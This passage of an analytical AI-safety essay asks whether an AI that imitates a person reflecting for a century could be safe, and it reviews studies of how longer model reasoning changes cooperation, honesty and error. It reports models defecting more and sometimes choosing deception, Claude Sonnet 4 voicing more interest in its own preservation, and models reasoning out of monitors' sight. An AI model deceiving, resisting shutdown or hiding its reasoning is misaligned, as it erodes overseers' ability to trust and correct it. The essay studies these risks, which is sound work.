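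In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the essayist Scott Alexander describes a defence against persuasive arguments. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and found each obviously correct as he read it. He concluded that in a subject he didn't know well, finding an argument convincing was very weak evidence that it was true, and that he was better off ignoring that evidence. He also observes that even the smartest people he knows can't refute certain arguments with extreme implications, yet don't live by them.

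This restraint is valuable because it works even when a person can't find the flaw in an argument. A century of reflection might strengthen it, since someone would have many more chances to be fooled and to remember it. However, it's a defence for non-experts. After a hundred years the head of the fund knows more about her plan than anyone alive, and she may feel she has earned the right to trust her own arguments.

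Even if the simulated person accepts a drastic conclusion, she may not act on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people's moral views will converge, notes that many people come to believe they should give more to charity and still don't. Professional ethicists, as we saw, also change their opinions more than their conduct. Whether this gap between belief and action remains a protection depends on what designers ask for. Christiano's 2012 proposal uses the values she settles on, so her conclusions count even if she wouldn't act on them. An imitator that predicts what she would do preserves some of the gap, though less if all she has to do is write a plan.

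### Habits that may not survive reflection

Another example from Forethought bears on restraint. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify treating your partner's interests as special. Most people would buy the present anyway.

The refusal to harm people may depend on similar feelings. If so, there is a fairly direct argument that long reflection is dangerous. Much of a person's restraint comes from habits and loyalties that she has never justified, and long reflection weakens whatever she can't justify. Unless something equally firm replaces those habits and loyalties, she will end up with less restraint than she started with.

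The second premise is more open to question. She can't justify everything she values by appeal to something else, and this applies to her concern for total welfare as much as to her loyalty to her partner. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why a person's wish to be consistent, which is just one of her values, should be able to eliminate the others. Someone who reflected well might see that it shouldn't, and keep her loyalties. But people who enjoy abstract thought probably value consistency more than most, and they are also the most likely to volunteer for a century of reflection.

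Social pressure also limits how unusual people's moral views become, because those who express very unusual ones risk losing friends and business. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely. In 1890 its president said he had received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A human who thinks for centuries in a stopped world has no neighbors or government to pressure her. This would free her from bad conventions as well as good ones, so it would make her less predictable but not clearly worse.

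### Whether the route decides the destination

All these arguments assume that reflection leads in a particular direction, but Carlsmith doubts that it has a single endpoint. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she would say that it brainwashes people, and afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Her later approval doesn't show which judgment is right, because a brainwashed person also approves of her new values.

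The order of events could also matter. A person who reads the novel in her first year may choose different books and ask different questions from one who reads it in her ninetieth. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the result might be determined by the designers' choices, such as whose brain they simulate, at what age they start, what surroundings they provide and when they stop. One reason to leave hunger out of the simulation is that the post's author is less charitable when hungry, but someone who never feels hungry may lose some of her sympathy for people who do.

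Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten meters in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. By this reasoning, people may agree about so much today only because they haven't thought for very long.

Aimless drift in a person's views would make a quantilizer that imitates her riskier, even if the drift favours neither caution nor radicalism. In the earlier bell curve of a person's willingness to do something terrible, she passes the threshold once in a million occasions. Suppose her views also take a random step each year, equally likely in either direction and typically a tenth as large as her ordinary variation. After a century, the chance that she is beyond the threshold is about 1 in 2,600, even though her average view hasn't moved. If something, such as rereading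 her first notes, undoes a tenth of her accumulated drift each year, the chance is only about 1.8 in a million. So even a weak pull back towards where she started would prevent almost all of the added risk.

Carlsmith thinks the people he might become through reflection could agree on some things even if they don't all end up with the same values. He doubts that many of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, and he says that torturing cats would be a mistake for him because no plausible version of him would approve. Similarly, an imitated human could have a low probability of catastrophe even if her possible future selves disagree about what is best, as long as nearly all of them rule out the same terrible things.

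Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raises a more worrying objection: all of those selves might fail together. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion about whether imitations of people could prevent dangerous AI, he shares the concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their imitations wouldn't be either. AI systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they trained on. People's values also developed in a narrow range of situations and may not work outside it. For example, people recoil from a neighbor with a hacking cough but not from a dangerous genome on a computer screen, and even someone who thinks for a very long time may never notice that a feeling she has always relied on is missing.

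A thought experiment of Carlsmith's supports keeping an imitated human's circumstances ordinary. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited time and patience and can go anywhere and see everything, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it more because it is so limited, and finds a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy much harder to judge. The ghost is similar to an imitated human given a long time to think. But Carlsmith assumes that the ghost stays sane and kind, and designers would need to know whether the imitated human would too.

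### Loneliness, boredom and drift

Yudkowsky says his proposal should not be based on the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People normally grow up among others, and he wants the prediction to include the social forces that make them nicer. A human who thinks for a long time without company is close to the case he wants to avoid.

The obvious remedy for the imitated human's isolation is to give her company. But copies of her would share her blind spots, and experiments on group polarization suggest that companions who already agree with her could make her views more extreme. Carlsmith suggests having a crowd of copies watch over one that is trying out a risky line of thought. In a stricter version, the explorers are sealed off, and a supervisor reads their conclusions only if the explorers pass a lie-detector test about whether they came across a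 dangerously persuasive idea. The test would catch an explorer who was hiding such an idea, but not one who had been completely persuaded by it, because she would honestly report that it was harmless.

Boredom is a less dramatic problem but perhaps a more likely one. After forty years on the same question she may badly want to stop, and if she can stop only by handing in a plan, she will hand one in. Designers could let her quit at any time without a plan, provided they count those blank answers before the quantilizer discards them. They could also give her evenings, walks and music. Breaks seem clearly worth having because they keep her life closer to the one in which her friends learned to trust her, but they also bring in new influences, such as persuasive novels.

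Restarts deal more directly with drift. A hundred fresh copies of the original could each think for a year and leave notes for the next, instead of one person thinking for a century. On the figures above, a year of random steps raises the chance of passing the threshold only from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Each copy also starts with the original's habits and can be shocked by the notes she reads.

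However, the notes could carry a bad idea from one copy to the next. Forethought warns of ideas that are likely to convert people who merely consider them, and that discourage further change so strongly that nobody who adopts them ever gives them up. If such an idea enters the notes in year 12, each of the next 88 copies will read it on her first morning. Restarts also limit what she can achieve. Forethought imagines explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE, and some insights from year 60 might be just as hard to explain to a copy who has just started. If a copy needs her whole year to catch up, she can't add anything.

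A compromise is to let her change in small steps, each of which the previous version understands and approves. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* includes a similar suggestion, that events shouldn't change faster than people can update their judgments of them. But a hundred approved steps can still produce a result that would horrify the original version. It would be safer to give that version a veto at the end as well. She might reject some excellent plans because she couldn't follow them, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is a plan that nobody can reverse.

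None of these remedies is guaranteed to work. We can already describe ways the process could fail, so we can't define the right answer as whatever it produces.

### Whether imitating humans is existentially safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that took over the world and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone. They don't discuss people who think for centuries, so each premise of their argument needs checking again before it is applied to such a person.

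One argument is that humans can't plan a world conquest. A fictional superintelligence written to take over the world wouldn't really do so, even if its actions were sent straight to an internet terminal, because human authors can't produce a plan that works. That seems right for an author who has only a weekend to think. The argument's examples of very thorough human effort are agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper and manufacturing ever smaller chips. The second is better evidence, since far more than a century of human thought has gone into chipmaking without it ever turning into a bid for world control. But those engineers divided the work, answered to managers and customers, and went home at night, and none of them spent a hundred years on one goal.

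*Just Imitate Humans?* shows how easily the two cases can be conflated. It proposes imitations that run much faster than a human thinks. At a million times normal speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, so the world would seem almost stopped to the imitation. The same discussion describes people as "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" in how they pursue goals. Some of these traits may hold only for people who are short of time. A person with a century to prepare should be less weak. Laziness is often a sensible way to save effort, which that person would not need to do. Conservatism and a dislike of big impacts might last, but whether they would is the point in dispute in the arguments about reflection.

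The premise about extinction seems more plausible, since a century of reflection is very unlikely to make most people indifferent to the end of humanity. But it covers only someone who first gains control and then lets everyone die. The head of the fund could release her virus without controlling anybody, while sincerely hoping to help. An imitator could therefore be existentially safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense and still have a high catastrophe probability.

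The argument also assumes that the imitation is accurate. This is its weakest premise, because checking it would require comparing the imitation with a real human who had thought for just as long.

More time to think may also make small faults in the imitated human's values matter more. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that even human-like motives with minor flaws can be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but argues that nobody needs to build such a system. That argument applies much better to a quantilizer that selects mildly among plans made after an afternoon of thought than to one that takes the top millionth of plans made after a century of thought.

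Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore strongest for small amounts of extra time. Billions of people have thought about something for a week, and what they did afterward is reassuring evidence about what the next person would do. Far fewer have spent decades on a single plan, and there is no record of anyone spending centuries on one.

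## What imitators and language models can show

A quantilizer would draw on an imitator's prediction of the long-thinking human, so her good judgment helps only as far as the prediction captures it. Researchers have tested how well models predict people who take more or less time over a question. They have also tested what happens when language models reason for longer, but this is a much looser analogue of giving an imitated human more time.

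### Predicting slow judgments

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made the most direct attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. If someone needs five hours to find the errors in a lecture, collecting millions of such verdicts as training data is impractical. But 30-second guesses are much quicker to collect, and many of them might help a model predict the careful verdicts.

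They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people worked out comparisons in their heads, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with a search engine to help. Each person gave a probability and could then revise it twice. The three periods lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds for quantities, and 30, 90 and 360 seconds for political statements, so no judgment took more than eight minutes.

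The table shows the typical error in predicting the slow judgments, in percentage points. Each figure is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Method of prediction | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 37 | 37 |
| Best method, full training data | 31 | 35 |
| Same method, with about 3% of the slow judgments | 34 | 36 |
| Assume everyone is certain of the truth | 46 | 49 |

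The best method barely beat a constant guess. It fitted a line through everyone's judgments on the same question, ignoring who was answering and what the question was about. So it can't predict anything about a question nobody has answered yet, such as what the head of the Parkinson's fund would do after a century.

The last row shows that predicting people would be certain of the truth was worse than predicting 50% every time, because people who have thought for a few minutes are often still unsure or wrong. Today's models know far more facts than those of 2018, which should help them predict people, but it also makes it easier to confuse what is true with what she would conclude. A system that gave the right answer about the virus instead of hers would be very welcome, but it would no longer be imitating her, so the argument that it is safe because she is trustworthy would no longer apply.

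Evans and colleagues judged their dataset a poor test. The fast and slow judgments were too similar, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions.

An earlier pilot had found larger gains from time. In Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on quantities, and from 56% to 65% on political statements. But on political statements the squared error tended to rise with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. The project's eventual goal was to predict what someone would think after about five days, but the pilot collected judgments only up to nine minutes and used professional fact-checkers' verdicts in place of five-day judgments.

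The project has no obvious direct successor. Ought, the research organization that ran it with Evans, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its *Predicting Slow Judgments* page.

### Simulated people

More recent work uses language models to simulate people, and some of it trains the models on psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports scores on experiments outside the training data. The published scores for one experiment, about gambles with possible losses, imply that a mid-sized model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 59% before this training and 61% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

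A model that only captures what people choose can also appear to capture how they think. Centaur, a larger model of this kind, accounted for 87% of the variation in how long people took to respond. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that people take longer when they are less sure what to choose, so any model that predicted their choices well would also predict their response times. That seems right, so the fit is no evidence that Centaur could predict what the same people would choose with more time.

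Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested the effect of time limits in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. Suppose an apartment has a rule against shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose. An earlier experiment had found that people forced to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to the wording than people given only 4 seconds did. Nunes and colleagues described these time limits to language models, but the models produced a single-digit answer in either case.

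The time limits didn't affect the answers of two of the first four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The answers of the other two shifted partly as people's do. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, Gemini Pro 1.5 classed the rule as broken 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait. For Claude 3, the figures were 89% and 98%. But when someone had broken only the rule's purpose, waiting made Claude 3's answers stricter, whereas it makes people more lenient. In a second group of four models, two matched the human pattern, and the effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions. A designer who told a model to imagine that she had a hundred years to think would be relying on this kind of effect.

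Simulations that reproduce a human effect tend to exaggerate it. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) used stories to test five known illusions about how long events seem to last. People showed them in 7 of 10 conditions, while the models showed all of them, generally more strongly. A model may have learned the textbook version of an effect. This is a particular problem for research on thinking time, because several of its well-known effects have shrunk or failed to replicate.

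In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the hardest test so far, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built simulated citizens from the survey answers of 498 people in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulation did not reproduce the real panel's initial opinions or how they changed.

In the same study, most of the apparent deliberation did not depend on anyone else's arguments. Between 35% and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds of discussion, but in five of the six models, groups ended up in nearly the same place when each member saw only its own contributions. With the main model, GPT-6 Sol, groups that started all in favor, evenly split or all against also ended close together on six of seven questions. On five of the seven, the real population's view lay outside the range of the groups' final positions.

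This is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a century. If a model drifts towards its own default conclusion within three rounds, a long simulation may end there whoever the model is supposed to imitate. A one-line reminder of the simulated citizens' starting positions sharply reduced the drift, but the designers still wouldn't know how much the real woman would have changed her mind.

### Extrapolating to a century

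To predict a century of a person's thought, the imitator has to extrapolate from much shorter periods. A century is more than six million times as long as eight minutes. One possibility is for the model to predict a day of her thought, add the prediction to her notes, and then predict the next day. Designers could at least collect records of real days to train it on.

But the errors can build up. Suppose each predicted day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a direction-changing idea that she would never have had. Over the 36,500 days of a century, there is a 97% chance of at least one such idea. She might later correct some of these errors, as real people do, but only if the model also predicts that ability correctly.

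In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple version of this. They trained models to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let the models continue from their own output. The share of the error that was random rose with every step. Larger models made smaller errors, but the consistent part of the error shrank much faster with size than the random part.

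The errors that matter most would hardly change a model's score on the usual measures. Suppose the imitated person would take some disastrous action once in a million occasions, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. That error changes the kind of score that *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports by about 0.0001, and the published scores have only two decimal places. Yet for a quantilizer that draws from the top 1%, the same error raises the upper limit on the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

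An imitator can be almost perfect by ordinary standards and still be useless here. Suppose its probabilities differ from hers by a total of only 0.1%, but that 0.1% consists of high-scoring plans she would never choose. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 could then draw all its plans from that 0.1%.

Errors might also make the imitator safer than she is. Simulated people usually vary less than real ones. In Nunes and colleagues' first study, people's answers to the same question on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.16. The models' answers had a standard deviation between 0.57 and 0.70, even after the researchers had adjusted the models to bring their spread closer to the human one. In the earlier example, her willingness to do something terrible follows a bell curve and crosses the threshold on one occasion in a million. An imitator whose curve is 20% too narrow would cross it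 on only about one in 700 million. That would make the quantilizer safer, but anyone using the simulation to find out how dangerous she is would badly underestimate the danger.

The benefit disappears if the narrow curve is centered in the wrong place. On one question about work and family, all of Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens chose a position that 61% of real South Koreans chose. If the same happened with a catastrophic plan, the imitator would almost certainly choose it, even though the person it imitates might well reject it.

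Another risk is that a language model may miss a small change in wording that changes the meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made such changes to moral scenarios. People adjusted their judgments, but the models gave nearly the same ratings as before. A model might similarly miss the difference between "release the virus after the trial" and "release the virus as the trial."

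Designers could test the extrapolation in stages. They could train the imitator on what she concludes within an hour and test it on what she concludes after a day, then train on days and test on weeks. If the predictions got much worse at each stage, designers would have little reason to trust them for a century of thinking. If the predictions stayed accurate, designers could be more confident about her ordinary choices, but even a year of testing would yield too few long deliberations to check predictions of her rare choices.

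### Cooperation and honesty

Language models can't replace the missing data about people, but researchers can make them reason for longer and see what changes. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explicitly compares intuition to an immediate answer or a short chain of reasoning, and deliberation to a long chain.

In one set of experiments, longer reasoning made models cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play games in which each player gains by keeping money but everyone does better if all share. They compared ordinary models with versions or related models designed to reason before answering, and ran each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

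| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods game, ordinary | Public goods game, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how long they reason, but Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps within GPT-4o. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen, with most of the drop in the first five or six steps.

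These effects are far too large to model people well, since human cooperation changes by about two percentage points in the comparable experiments. They also vary widely between companies' models, so training probably matters more than reasoning itself. A selfish model isn't necessarily dangerous. When one player treated another unfairly, o1, as a third party, paid to punish the offender 59% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. More reasoning made the model less helpful but also less likely to hurt anyone, although the results on punishment were mixed for DeepSeek and Claude.

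Experiments on honesty suggest the opposite. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's analysis when telling the truth would cost a raise of up to $100,000. They told the models to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered at once. Reasoning raised the probability of an honest answer, and longer reasoning generally raised it further.

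Yuan and colleagues contrast this with studies in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate. The wider evidence on people is less clear, because being hurried or tired made them lie more when the lie would hurt no particular person. So models and people may differ less than the contrast suggests.

When Yuan and colleagues reworded the question, asked again or added random noise inside the model, dishonest answers often became honest, but honest answers rarely changed. The researchers suggest that reasoning moves the model between possible answers until it settles on the more stable one, which is usually honest. If people work similarly, the effect of long thought depends on which of a person's conclusions are stable. A passing temptation would fade, but a terrible plan that survived rewording and second thoughts would become more likely with time.

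Extra reasoning changes some choices very little. In another experiment by Nunes and colleagues, five newer models judged rule-breaking at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to a rule's wording as effort increased, whereas people give it more weight after a 15-second wait.

### Distraction and erratic errors

Longer reasoning can even turn right answers into wrong ones. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant puzzles or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. With irrelevant puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning lengthened. With five puzzles, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about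 30%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with computer code it improved when told to reason more.

The written reasoning suggests why. Models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the puzzles, apparently trying to use everything in the question. A person with a century to think could easily do the same, and give weight to considerations she would have been right to ignore. But the researchers designed these trick questions to expose the problem. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

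They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, a result that bears more directly on safety. Other models didn't show the same pattern, and a model's questionnaire answers about itself are weak evidence of what it would do.

Hägele and colleagues asked whether long reasoning leads models to repeat the same mistake or to make a different one each time. They had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models answer each question many times, usually at least 30, and measured how much of the error came from inconsistency. The tasks included hard science questions, programming and questions about safety. In all of them, the longer the models reasoned, the more inconsistent their errors or answers were.

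That could be because hard questions cause both long reasoning and erratic mistakes. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question into those with shorter and longer reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were much more erratic, though about equally accurate. Yet when the researchers told the models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and the errors became slightly less erratic for every model except Sonnet 4. A long answer may therefore be a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong. The effect of assigned time is more relevant to a designer who gives someone a century to think, and on these questions that effect was mildly good.

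In a quantilizer, erratic errors are easier to remove than consistent ones, since designers could average a hundred independent verdicts on a plan before carrying it out. But if nobody does this, erratic thinking spreads small probabilities over many strange plans, and the quantilizer picks the ones that score best.

### How far the analogy goes

Reasoning models learn to think partly from human writing and partly from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever reasoning leads to rewarded answers, often on problems that a computer can check. When o1 stops cooperating after some thought, that may reflect a habit of treating every game as a problem with a correct answer. Its behavior is weak evidence of what the same amount of thought does to a person with friends and a conscience.

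Models can also reason without writing their reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that several of the properties that let people tell what AI systems are doing are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. So an experiment that compares a model "with" and "without" reasoning may be comparing two unknown amounts of reasoning.

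Even long written reasoning can be a poor guide to the decision that follows it. Yuan and colleagues had another model read the reasoning, which averaged nearly 1,000 words, with the decision removed, and guess what the decision was. It recognized 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, about the same as guessing. Reading the notes of a simulated human who thinks for a long time might likewise give no warning of her final plan.

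The full reasoning in that test averaged about 1,200 words, which is hardly comparable to a century of thought. Someone who thought in words at the pace of speech, about 150 a minute, would produce that much in eight minutes and about four billion words in a century of 12-hour days.

Most of these experiments also used models that are now well behind the best, and none tested for rare disasters. A hundred runs of each game were enough for Li and Shirado to see cooperation collapse, but that many would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs.
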